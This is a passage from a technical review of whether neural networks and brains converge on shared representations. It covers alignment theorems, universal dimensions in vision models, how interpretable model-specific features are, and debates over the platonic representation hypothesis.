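| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 2.12 |

The output of A's curve unit bends at 0, while the outputs of B's two units bend at 1 and −1. A linear map can stretch, flip and add B's outputs, but it cannot move their bends, so no weighted sum of them reproduces the output of A's curve unit, even though the two networks were related by a simple rotation before the ReLU.

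Suppose two networks are weakly aligned, with no error, both just before an activation function and at the next layer. Their bends must then fall in the same places. Each bend comes from one unit, so the units must match too, which means the networks are strongly aligned.

This applies only to axes that the network *uses*, meaning that the inputs fall on both sides of the unit's zero point and the unit has at least one non-zero weight to the next layer. Otherwise the bend doesn't affect the network's output. Yamins and Nayebi prove a similar result for softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, using the function's curvature instead of a bend.

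They measure a task's difficulty by m(ε), the smallest number of used axes with which a network of the given architecture can bring its error down to ε. If the layer has *d* units, then

AxisAlign ≥ m(ε)/d,

where AxisAlign is the fraction of units with an exact partner in the other network. If a layer has 500 units and the task cannot be solved with fewer than 300 used axes, at least 60% of the units must match. If the layer has 5,000 units and the task still needs only 300, the guarantee drops to 6%. The true fraction may be higher, since a network can use more axes than it needs.

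The theorem applies to units that mix features as well as to pure ones. If a used unit in one network blends curves, fur and wheels, its partner in the other must blend them in the same proportions. This conflicts with the idea that each system mixes its features in its own way, which lowers the best match to 1/√n.

### Zippering

The first theorem assumes that two networks are already weakly aligned at neighbouring layers. A second set of results, the zippering theorems, assumes weak alignment only at the last layer, which is easier to satisfy because two networks that solve the same task well should have similar outputs. If the networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no layer contains redundant units, alignment at the last layer forces the units of the layer before it to match. The same argument then applies to each earlier layer in turn.

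Different hidden layers might produce the same output, for instance if someone inserted a few layers that do a lot of computation but together leave their input unchanged. Yamins and Nayebi show that minimality rules out most such cases, and that the rest have zero volume in the space of all possible weights.

In practice, two networks never agree exactly. The approximate version guarantees that

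AxisAlign ≥ 1 − e²L² / ((1 − θ)²d)

one layer back from the end, where *e* is the error in the final alignment, θ is how accurate a match has to be, and L limits how much the error can grow from one layer to the one before. Each further step back multiplies the subtracted term by another L². With invented values of e = 0.1, θ = 0.9, d = 500 and L = 2, at least 99% of units match one layer back and at least 49% match four layers back. Five layers back, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

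The theorem is named after a pattern that Thobani and colleagues found in copies of AlexNet, whose representations diverged after each activation function and converged again at the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi interpret the divergence as a sign that the networks use their units, and suggest that the next set of weights removes what is specific to each copy. But the divergence also suggests that the units do not fully match across copies. If every unit had a counterpart that differed only by a positive scale factor, the copies would remain linearly related after the ReLU.

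The theory also complicates comparisons of geometry. Suppose one network has a curve unit and a fur unit, and another has nine copies of the curve unit and one fur unit. The axes match, and a linear map can convert either network's responses into the other's. But in the first network, an image with only a curve and an image with only fur are equally far from a blank image, while in the second, the curve image is three times as far away as the fur image. Networks can therefore share their axes and still score poorly on comparisons of geometry, which matters for tests of the platonic hypothesis that rely on distances.

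### Applying the theorems to real networks and brains

Yamins and Nayebi write that convergence between networks and brains is probably "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks. This claim applies to real systems only if their solutions are minimal and their tasks are hard enough.

Large networks have far more weights than they need, but Yamins and Nayebi point out that this doesn't make most of their axes redundant. A standard vision transformer has 768 units in its main stream, which isn't many for describing the visual world. They also argue that the added capacity in larger language models must be useful, because the models keep improving as they grow. This is a reasonable argument against m/d being tiny, but it concerns whole networks and doesn't show how many axes any one layer needs. They suggest measuring that by narrowing layers, pruning units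 or retraining at smaller widths. They also haven't calculated the constants in the approximate bounds, so the theorems don't yet give a figure for any real network.

It is harder to say whether brains are minimal. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution would favour minimal brains because they use less energy. But an animal also has to survive losing some of its brain cells, which is a reason to have spare ones.

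Their theorems also apply to two solutions to the same task, but a macaque's visual cortex is not trained to sort photographs into ImageNet categories. Yamins and Nayebi distinguish their theory from the platonic representation hypothesis on this point, and expect a much lower minimum level of agreement between systems that learn different tasks in the same world. A comparison between a photo classifier and a visual cortex lies somewhere between these two cases.

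The most serious difficulty is the requirement for weak alignment. The exact theorem requires that the map between the two systems lose no information, so each system has to predict the other. Networks and cortex are far from this. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, says that networks explain about half the variance in IT cells, and prediction in the other direction is worse. The approximate theorems allow for some error, but without the constants nobody can tell whether they guarantee anything when errors are this large. Some of the error comes from small samples of cells, and Yamins and Nayebi note that uneven sampling can distort comparisons, so the true gap may be smaller.

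Differences in architecture are less of a problem. Versions of the zippering theorem cover networks with different widths and depths, and one allows a layer's axes to be spread over several nearby layers of the other network. The main proofs cover networks that pass activity forward through their layers, whereas cortex also has many feedback connections, but Yamins and Nayebi expect the core ideas to extend to recurrent networks. The argument about rare exceptions also has a gap, because training does not sample evenly from all possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason for training to favour the exceptions, but they leave the question open.

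### The puzzle of the residual stream

Each block in a transformer reads from a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Inside the block, an attention step mixes information between positions in the text, and a small network called an MLP applies an activation function to each of its units. The theory predicts privileged axes inside the MLP and recurring structure in the attention step. It does not predict privileged axes in the residual stream, because no activation function acts on that stream's coordinates one at a time.

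Kapoor and colleagues reported a negative result for privileged axes in vision transformers, which Yamins and Nayebi attribute to testing in the residual stream. But de Varda and colleagues found privileged axes in the residual stream. Recurring axes are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that a hard task forced them through the mechanism in the proof. This doesn't refute the theorems, which give sufficient conditions for matching axes and don't exclude other causes.

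One possible cause is Adam, a popular training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately and so treats the native axes differently from rotated ones. This could make features line up with the axes, but it would not obviously lead two models to learn the same features. De Varda and colleagues suggest a link between the two explanations. If a coordinate of the residual stream gets most of its input from a few MLP units, its tuning may resemble theirs, and those units could recur for the reasons Yamins and Nayebi give. This is easy to test by checking whether the most privileged coordinates receive their input from privileged MLP units.

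The difference between language and vision is also hard to interpret, because De Varda and colleagues compared the residual streams of language models with earlier results from convolutional networks. Both the kind of layer and the kind of data differed. They suggest that language may require the same units to serve many purposes, from grammar to meaning, which would push its features off the axes. But Kapoor and colleagues' negative result in vision transformers suggests that the kind of layer may matter more. Running the same test on MLP units in language models would help separate the effects of layer and data.

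### How the three positions fare

If the world fixes features, we would expect native axes to match across networks and brains better than rotated ones, and to come close to the best possible match. The results for vision and hearing fit this well. In language models, native axes match only slightly better than rotated ones, and the best rotation does much better. The proposed causes also include factors other than the world, namely the demands of a shared task, activation functions that act on single units, and the resources needed to run a brain.

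If networks see differently from brains, we would expect axes to recur among networks but not between networks and brains. The matches between sensory cortex and networks are evidence against a sweeping version of that view, but not against Muzellec and Kar's finding that networks have some units that cannot be predicted from brain activity. This is because the rotation test does not detect surplus network units when brain responses are the target, and neither do ordinary predictions of brain activity.

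Rotation makes a difference in every setting that Khosla and colleagues and de Varda and colleagues report, so single units are not, in general, arbitrary mixtures. Most of the structure two systems share may still lie off their native axes in language models, where the best rotation far outperforms the native one. This is less plausible for convolutional vision networks, so searching them for units that match cells is a reasonable strategy. In the residual stream of a language model, a native unit is only slightly better than a random direction.

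## What the shared and unshared parts of a representation contain

The rotation test can show that two systems share axes, but not what those axes respond to. Judging whether people can understand a network also requires knowing what the shared and unshared parts contain. Networks might share the features that people recognise and differ only in a small remainder that has little influence, or the unshared part might be large, important and unreadable. CCN (2025), a computational neuroscience conference, held a debate on the related question of whether features that networks don't share with each other must also fail to match the brain.

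### Universal dimensions

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined more than 200,000 dimensions from vision networks, each a direction in the space of a layer's unit responses. They found these dimensions with principal component analysis, which ranks perpendicular directions by how much the layer's responses vary along them. This method avoids counting the same information more than once when several units carry it.

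Each dimension got two scores, based on 872 photographs that eight people had also seen in a brain scanner. For the first score, Chen and Bonner fitted a linear map from another network's activity to the dimension and measured the correlation *r* between predicted and actual values on photographs left out of the fit. They repeated this with each of the other *m* networks in the set and took the median:

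universality(d) = median(r_d1, r_d2, …, r_dm).

For the second score, brain similarity, they predicted the dimension from each person's voxels and averaged the correlations. Because the prediction runs from brain to network, as in Muzellec and Kar's reverse test, it can detect dimensions that the brain lacks.

One set of networks contained 20 copies of ResNet-18 that started from different random weights. Another had 19 networks with different architectures, and a third had nine ResNet-50s trained on different tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles or detecting how an image had been rotated. In all three sets, most dimensions scored near zero both on how widely the networks shared them and on how well brain activity predicted them, while a small group scored high on both. Very few dimensions were easy to predict from the brain but found in only a few networks. The dimensions these networks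 share with human visual cortex therefore seem to depend little on architecture or task.

Chen and Bonner then reduced each network to its ten or five most universal dimensions and compared its representational geometry with the brain's. The similarity barely fell in any set of trained networks, and on average it rose slightly. In the second-to-last layer of the ResNet-50s, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped photographs into people, sports, animals and food. Distances between photographs on these dimensions correlated with distances between their captions at 0.37, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, but these mostly reflected broad gradients of brightness and were harder to predict from the brain.

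A LessWrong post, *universal dimensions of visual representation*, calls the study some of the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that the structure of the world leads many kinds of learner to the same abstractions as humans. The shared dimensions support that idea, but if most dimensions are idiosyncratic, one could also cite the study as evidence that networks mostly differ.

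Counting dimensions overstates how much of a representation is idiosyncratic, because the universal dimensions tend to be the ones along which a network's activity varies most, and most of the others account for very little variation. The regressions may also miss dimensions that are only weakly present in another network, since they use only 872 photographs, while the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units.

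Variance also explains part of the link between universality and brain similarity. Across the three sets, their correlation was 0.61 to 0.68, but it fell to between 0.29 and 0.40 when Chen and Bonner controlled for each dimension's rank by variance. So shared dimensions match the brain better than their variance alone would predict, but the relationship is much weaker than it appears without this control.

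Universality scores also depend on which networks are in the set. Chen and Bonner point out that if someone trained a group of networks to count the red pixels in an image, the red-pixel count would score as universal even though it has little to do with ordinary networks or the brain.

In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024) selected one set of sentences and images on which the representations of high-performing models agreed, and another on which they disagreed. The models predicted brain responses better for the stimuli on which they agreed. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models align with brains because both have converged on the same representations. Choosing the level of agreement in advance makes this a stronger test than looking for a correlation afterwards. But the two sets of stimuli could differ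 in other ways, such as familiarity, which might make brain responses easier to predict whether or not models and brains have converged.

### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 models

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether they could tell what the unshared dimensions represent, which neither of the previous two studies did. The study gave 162 vision models the same 22,248 photographs, twelve for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activity of each model's second-to-last layer.

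For each model they built a table S of how similarly it responded to every pair of photographs, with values from 0 to 1. They then looked for a smaller table W, with one row per photograph and 50 columns, such that

S ≈ WWᵀ,

with no negative entries in W. Each column is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly each photograph belongs to it. One column might have high values for food, for instance, and another for anything round. Because no entry is negative, one dimension cannot cancel another, which tends to make the dimensions easier to interpret. Every dimension is a list of values for the same photographs, so Mahner and colleagues could compare models directly even when their layers had different numbers of units.

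A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models, after a correction for chance. To find these partners, the 50 dimensions of one model were paired one to one with the 50 of another so that the total agreement was as high as possible. Agreement between two dimensions was the square of their cosine similarity.

The correction is necessary because two lists without negative numbers will always look somewhat alike. Mahner and colleagues shuffled the photographs in the other model's table 1,000 times, repeated the pairing each time, and noted the level of agreement *a* that only 5% of shuffles exceeded. They then rescaled the real agreement *s* as

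adjusted agreement = (s − a) / (1 − a),

and set negative results to zero. If *s* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.2, for example, the adjusted agreement is 0.5.

The scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54, with an average of 0.20. Random noise scored 0.03 and untrained networks 0.05 when compared with the trained ones, so the higher average among trained networks reflects real convergence. The highest possible score is below 1, because repeating the factorisation on a single model from a different random start does not give exactly the same dimensions. The median agreement between such repeats was 0.84, so even the most universal dimension reached only about 64% of this ceiling.

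Mahner and colleagues looked for design choices that would explain how universal a network's dimensions are. Neither size nor accuracy predicted it. Architecture made no statistically significant difference among models trained on the same images, nor did training on a larger version of ImageNet. Among 25 networks trained on different tasks with the same indoor scenes, those that classified objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those that worked on edges or image noise. But all 25 scored low compared with the full set, as did a network trained only on faces, which suggests that narrow training reduces how much a network shares with others.

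A comparison of nine transformers suggests that captions are not necessary for universal dimensions. Those trained on images alone scored at least as high as those trained to match images with captions. This counts against the idea that models converge on human categories because people labelled their training data, but with so few models it is only weak evidence that language has no effect.

### What people could read

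Mahner and colleagues then chose 1,059 dimensions to represent the full range of universality and showed people the 64 photographs with the highest values on each. Participants said whether the photographs shared a concept, a visual property such as colour or texture, both, or neither. The majority answer was "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions but only 4% of the most universal. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, people saw a shared concept, with or without a shared visual property.

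When Mahner and colleagues split the raters into two groups, the groups' majority answers agreed only a little over half the time, though that is well above chance with four possible answers. Other evidence supports the ratings. Dimensions that could be predicted better from the objects' names tended strongly to be more universal (a correlation of 0.62 or 0.68, depending on the method), but simple image statistics showed no such relationship. About 78% of the variation in the most universal tenth of dimensions was between kinds of object, while about 71% of the variation in the least universal tenth was between photographs of the same kind of object.

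The second-to-last layer prepares the model's output, so it might represent concepts more than other layers do. Mahner and colleagues repeated the study at three earlier depths, and people found the more universal dimensions easier to interpret at each depth. In early layers, few of those dimensions were about concepts. A shared feature, such as a curve detector, can therefore be easy to interpret without representing a concept.

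A dimension that participants rated "neither" may still be interpretable. Participants rated 18 grids in about six minutes, or roughly 20 seconds each. Olah and colleagues needed far longer to understand the high-low frequency detectors, and the photographs that activated those detectors most strongly included hummingbirds, microphones and watermarks. A participant might well have answered "neither" for those too. When most raters considered a dimension visual, the others chose "neither" most often. Mahner and colleagues also note that dimensions with low universality often involve subtle textures.

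Still, 20 seconds is not the whole explanation. Three AI models also described the photographs for each dimension. For one of the least universal dimensions, which all ten raters had labelled "neither", two of the models reported no common theme. The third reported only that many of the photographs showed a single colourful subject against a fairly plain background.

Some of these dimensions may also be artefacts of the factorisation. Agreement between repeated factorisations of the same model was high for most dimensions but as low as 0.23 for some. A dimension that changes between runs is unlikely to recur in other models or to make sense to raters. Testing the link between universality and readability on the stable dimensions alone would show how much of it this instability explains.

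### How much the model-specific dimensions matter

Mahner and colleagues tested whether the unreadable dimensions have so little influence that people could ignore them. They removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the model's similarity table. The loss was almost unrelated to universality (median correlation within models of 0.08), so removing a dimension that no other model shares typically worsens the reproduction about as much as removing one that most models share.

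This makes it hard to dismiss the unshared part as residue. In Chen and Bonner's study, by contrast, the universal dimensions carried most of the variance. The difference is probably due to the methods. Principal component analysis yields as many dimensions as a layer has units, and most of them carry very little variance. Mahner and colleagues extracted only 50 dimensions, which leaves out these small ones. The differences they found between models are therefore in the larger parts of the representations, where differences are more surprising.

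The model-specific dimensions matter less for predicting brain activity. Mahner and colleagues used the 50 dimensions of each model to predict recordings from 298 sites in the IT of two macaques that had seen the same photographs. Models with more universal dimensions predicted IT better, with a correlation of 0.74 across models. This correlation barely changed after controlling for how closely each model's dimensions followed object categories, so the fact that both IT and the universal dimensions sort objects into categories does not by itself explain it.

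Some of the correlation could come from weak models. The 25 networks trained on indoor scenes have few universal dimensions, and if they also predict IT poorly, they would strengthen the correlation. Comparing dimensions within each model avoids this problem. Mahner and colleagues found that the more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted IT better than the other half.

The same pattern appeared in human judgements. In one task, people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. The universal half of a model's dimensions predicted 42% of the choices and the model-specific half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The model-specific half therefore contains a little information relevant to human judgements.

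This evidence can't show that IT lacks the model-specific dimensions. It comes from using models to predict responses at recording sites, so a dimension that doesn't improve the predictions may be absent from IT or may vary in cells that nobody recorded. Chen and Bonner instead predicted model dimensions from human brain scans and found little trace of most idiosyncratic ones, but scans can miss features that only a few cells carry.

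Mahner and colleagues also tested nine models that other researchers had trained further to match human judgements of similarity. Universality rose in eight of the nine, from 0.20 to 0.26 on average, and prediction of IT also improved. Some of the increase in universality may come from imitating another network rather than from becoming more like humans, because the extra training copied a teacher model that had itself been adjusted to human judgements.

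### Visual and semantic properties

The most universal dimensions are mostly about concepts, but networks may still rely on concepts less than people do. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared people with VGG-16, an image classifier, using the odd-one-out task. The study used 4.7 million human choices and generated 20 million for VGG-16 by treating the object whose activity differed most from the other two as the network's answer. It then found a small set of dimensions that would reproduce each set of choices, 68 for people and 70 for the network.

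Two experts judged whether each dimension was mainly visual, mainly semantic or a mixture. The human dimensions were mostly semantic. Many more were visual or mixed in VGG-16 and four other networks, though the difference was smaller in CLIP, which learned from images and captions.

The network's dimensions nevertheless looked easy to understand. The experts found only about 9% of them unclear, compared with 7% of the human ones. Images that Mahner and colleagues generated to maximise a dimension fitted the labels, and so did heat maps of the parts of a photograph that influenced it. The researchers found differences by searching for images that scored high on a human dimension but low on the network's closest match, or the reverse. The network's version of an animal dimension gave low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh. Its version of a string dimension included thin,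 curvy objects that were not string.

A label can fit the images that activate a dimension most strongly and still be wrong about many others, as Cammarata and colleagues found with weak responses in their curve detector. A label can also hide different reasons for the same answer, since the network and people often used different dimensions to pick the same odd one out.

It is less clear that this makes the network different from the visual cortex. People judging similarity can use everything they know about an object, including what it is for. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that the human visual system may recognise objects with a mainly visual strategy. The texture-like code that Jagadeesh and Gardner found in category-selective cortex fits that possibility. A network could resemble those areas more closely than it resembles people's similarity judgements, which also draw on the rest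 of the brain.

Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, used brain scans of five people to test whether the brain and a vision network represent specific properties in the same way. He first defined a change, such as from inanimate to animate, as a direction in the representation of a separate model. He then translated the change into the network's activity in two ways, directly and by way of brain activity. If the brain and the network represent the change in the same way, the two results should match. The score is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the match is no better than with shuffled pairs.

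Of the six properties in the main analysis, the distinction between animate and inanimate things matched best, at 0.39, and the next best was at 0.52. Semantic changes matched best between higher visual cortex and deep layers, while changes in simple properties such as brightness matched best between early visual cortex and early layers. This agrees with the finding that concepts are prominent in what networks and brains share. But the test can only examine properties that people have named, so it can't reveal a shared feature that people have no concept for.

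### Features that similarity measures miss

Kamitani also simulated a brain that represented an object's position, size, angle and colour. One model kept only the position, and another kept only the other three properties. Five standard measures of similarity could not show which properties each model had lost. One measure, based on the best-matching direction in the brain and the model, gave 0.99 for both models. Testing the properties separately showed that the two models shared none of them.

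*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more systematic problem. It discusses experiments in which small networks had to report two properties of the same input. One was easy to compute from a weighted sum of the inputs, and the other required a complicated combination of them. The networks learned to report both perfectly, even on new inputs. Yet in the last layer before the output, the easy property accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%.

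A simple calculation shows what this does to similarity scores. Suppose network A represents both properties, with ten times as much variance for the easy one, while network B represents only the easy property and network C only the hard one. By the geometric measure from the discussion of superposition, A and B score

(10 × 10 + 1 × 0) / √((10² + 1²) × 10²) = 0.995.

Networks A and C have a similarity score of only 0.10. Network B looks almost identical to A, even though it lacks half of what A computes. Lampinen and colleagues report the same pattern in trained networks, where those that computed both properties looked very similar to those trained only on the easy one.

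Part of the reason is that networks usually learn easy properties first, and early learning has a stronger effect on the representation. When researchers trained a network on the hard property first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The other reason is that there are more ways to compute a hard property. Suppose two networks detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. One has a unit for "at least one" and another for "both", and subtracts the second from the first. The other has a unit for "only the first" and another for "only the second", and adds them.

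| Inputs that are on | At least one, both | Only the first, only the second | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| First | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The first network's units respond the same way whichever single input is on, and the second network's units respond the same way when neither input is on as when both are. Each network discards a distinction that the other keeps, so no map can fully convert one network's responses into the other's, even though both give the same outputs. Two systems can therefore share a computation and still fail to match, even without superposition.

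Researchers sometimes use agreement between animals as a ceiling for how well a model should predict brain activity. Lampinen and colleagues warn that the activity in one brain that researchers can't predict from another may include important features that individuals represent in incompatible ways. A model could reach the ceiling and still lack those features.

Their warning applies to the evidence for universal dimensions. When Chen and Bonner reduced networks to ten dimensions, their measure of geometry gave little weight to low-variance features, so losing a hard feature would hardly have changed the result. The dimensions for animals and food are not easy in the sense of being a weighted sum of pixels. But Lampinen and colleagues report that networks also give more variance to properties that are common in training data, and animals and food are common in photographs.

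The universal dimensions could therefore be real and shared with the brain even if much of the computation in both systems has not been compared. Whether brains have the same bias is unknown.

### From readable dimensions to coverage

The 78% figure covers only the least universal dimensions, so it is not the share of a typical model that people cannot understand. If half of a model's dimensions were at each end of the scale, people would be unable to interpret about 41% of them. But real models also have many dimensions in between, and the share depends on how one divides the activity into dimensions. Experts who examined VGG-16 found only about 9% of its dimensions unclear, but that study used another method and chose from dimensions that had proved reproducible. The 78% and 9% figures both come from methods that look for a small number of parts that people might understand, which probably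 raises the share that they do.

The figures also depend on what counts as a description. Coverage includes concepts that people could learn, but neither study let people study a dimension for long or experiment with it. Letting them do so would probably raise the share of readable dimensions. Requiring a description to predict how a dimension responds to new images would probably lower it. VGG-16's animal dimension counts as readable if a plausible label is enough, but a person who relied on that label would be wrong about how the dimension responds to the cages.

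Neither study can estimate coverage for features that barely affect similarity. A hard property with little variance may not appear among a model's 50 dimensions, so raters would never see it. Mahner and colleagues add that their method cannot separate features in superposition. A dimension that seems to have no theme might be a mixture of several readable features, like InceptionV1's unit for cats and cars. Better tools could then raise coverage without any change to the model.

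The test of importance measured how much removing a dimension changed the similarity table, but nobody checked whether it also changed the model's answers. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, two properties mattered equally to the output although one had ten times the variance of the other. Similarly, some of the unreadable dimensions that shape a model's similarity table may have little effect on its decisions.

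The choice of models and images probably makes the representations look easier to interpret. Mahner and colleagues note that their 162 models were mostly built for tasks that people find useful, and that the photographs showed everyday objects. We would most expect a network's features to match concepts people already have words for under these conditions. Mahner and colleagues suggest repeating the study with complex scenes and with images that have little relevance to humans.

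## Whether the match with brains grows as models become more capable

Most of the networks in these comparisons are image classifiers or language models with a few billion parameters, and the strongest models of 2026 can do far more. Whether the results carry over to these stronger models depends on how the match with brains changes as models improve. The platonic hypothesis predicts that the match gets closer.

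Researchers can plot capability against the similarity between two models, how well a model's activity predicts a brain's, or the share of single units that have a matching cell. These measures are easy to confuse, but they need not rise together. Two language models might become more alike because both have learned tax law, which wouldn't help either of them predict activity in the visual cortex. Researchers have measured similarity between models for dozens of vision and language models, and prediction of brain activity for many vision networks and a range of openly available language models. There is little data on how the share of matching single units changes with capability.

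### Counting shared neighbours

For *n* inputs, the overlap of nearest neighbours that Huh and colleagues use to compare two models is

s = (1/nk) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|,

where N_A(i) is the set of the *k* inputs closest to input *i* in model A, and N_B(i) is the same for model B. To compare vision with language, they took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and set *k* to 10. They tried every pair of layers and kept the best score. Two unrelated models would share about k/(n − 1) of their neighbours, or 0.01. The top score of 0.16 therefore means that an image and its caption had on average 1.6 of their ten neighbours in common, where chance would give 0.1.

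Language models that were better at predicting text aligned more closely with vision models, in a roughly linear relationship. More detailed captions also increased this alignment, so part of the gap between images and text comes from what captions leave out. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a varied set of visual tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did.

Huh and colleagues give two reasons why size itself should matter. A larger network can compute more functions, so the best representation is more likely to be among them. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and more strongly as they grow. They describe an ideal endpoint as well. If training rewards a model for telling which observations occur close together in time, then under certain conditions its representations of *a* and *b* satisfy

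⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c,

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together and *c* is a constant. Suppose every event in the world produces exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events produce the same ones. The probabilities are then identical for images and text, so a vision model and a language model would agree on every distance.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the evidence is much weaker than that. Two models can agree on which inputs are neighbours and still disagree about how far apart they are.

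### Width, depth and chance

Bigger models can also score higher on similarity measures without having more in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, partly using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, CKA calculates how similar the responses to every pair of inputs are, then measures how well the two models' sets of similarities agree.

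If two models respond at random, CKA should be near zero, but with a limited number of inputs it grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of units in a layer and *n* is the number of inputs. In the Wikipedia comparison this ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8. The overlap of neighbours largely avoids this problem because its chance level depends only on *n* and the number of neighbours compared, *k*. Depth can inflate both measures. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs of layers and two 40-layer models offer 1,600, so the deeper models' best pair will score higher by chance alone.

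To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles they set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

s′ = (s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if *s* is below τ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small pair of models scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large pair scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25. The corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.20, so the apparent gain from size has gone.

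Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For another measure of global geometry, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for the overlap of neighbours it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only short distances showed no alignment after the correction. As models become more capable, they therefore seem to become more similar in which inputs they place close together, but not in how close they place them. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They conclude that global convergence largely disappears, although the remaining correlation of 0.45 may still reflect a weaker trend.

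Width may also bring real similarity. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, treat a representation as a sum of a few attributes, each with its own direction. In a wider layer these directions can be closer to right angles, so unrelated attributes interfere less and two models that represent the same attributes match more closely. SAE features from 30 models fitted this pattern, overlapping less in wider models. On this account, neighbours can match while distances differ because two models may represent the same attributes of an object but weight them differently. Bangachev and colleagues offer this as a rival explanation of why wide models look alike. It doesn't undermine the correction, because shuffling real responses removes only the similarity that survives without the right pairing. They also note that Huh and colleagues had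 found only a very weak trend with CKA.

Shi and colleagues object to how the correction handles layers. CKA's chance level depends on how many directions a layer's activity effectively uses, which differs between layers. When the analysis keeps the best score from each shuffle, the layers with the highest chance level set the threshold, even if the real match is in other layers. If that chance level rises with model size, it can cancel a real trend. They tested this in four families of language models by calculating the rank correlation between model size and CKA with vision models, where a value of 1 means that every step up in size raised the score.

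| Language models | Parameters (billions) | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held in Pythia, where CKA grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend did not change direction in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. That seems right, partly because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each in this test, too few for any trend across sizes to be statistically significant.

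The results also depend on how researchers prepare the data. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activity values before they compare models. After Shi and colleagues subtracted the chance level, the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models showed trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the overlap of neighbours with clipping, and −1.00 and −0.92 without it. Even the growth in shared neighbours, which Gröger and colleagues accept, can therefore reverse depending on whether researchers clip extreme values.

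### Finer distinctions

A thousand images may be too few for a demanding test. If a set contains only two photographs of cars, any reasonably good model will pair them. In a set with thousands of cars, a vision model may pair a car with another in the same pose, while a language model pairs its caption with one about the same make.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the number of neighbours, *k*, at 10 and searched among up to 15 million images. As the set grew, the overlap between a language model and the vision model DINOv2 fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of at least 0.35. When *k* was always 1% of the set, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. With a million images, stronger language models had an advantage when *k* was 1% of the set but not when *k* was 10.

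Koepke and colleagues also extended the capability curve to newer models, using the original 1,024 images and a total of 55 language models. When they measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the earlier trend predicted the newer models' alignment with DINOv2 less accurately than those models' average alignment would have. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to text prediction. Alignment levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2, which makes it less likely that the vision model itself imposed the limit.

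Shi and colleagues reply that a fixed *k* in a larger set tests finer distinctions, so at least part of the collapse comes from the change of scale. Koepke and colleagues agree that the scale changes, but argue that full convergence would have to include these finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues also found that scale affects some pairs of models much more than others. As their set grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap fell much more slowly between vision models, and hardly at all between copies of a Pythia model.

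Comparisons with brains nearly always use small sets of images, because a person can view only a limited number in a scanner. Chen and Bonner's study of universal dimensions used 872 images, fewer than the original test of the platonic hypothesis. A strong match on such a small set may reflect little more than agreement about broad categories.

### Vision models and the visual cortex

Huh and colleagues titled their short section on brains "Models are increasingly aligning to brains". In it, they cite studies that found a match and argue that brains and models face the same problem of extracting structure from images, text and sounds. They do not measure whether the match grows.

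Findings on whether more capable models match brains better have been mixed. Yamins and colleagues (2014) presented networks optimised for performance as good predictors of higher visual cortex. But Linsley and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, reported that networks had become more accurate at recognising objects and worse at predicting inferotemporal cortex. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) states the general lesson in its title. The 2023 result describes the networks of that time, so it doesn't show how well current ones predict that region.

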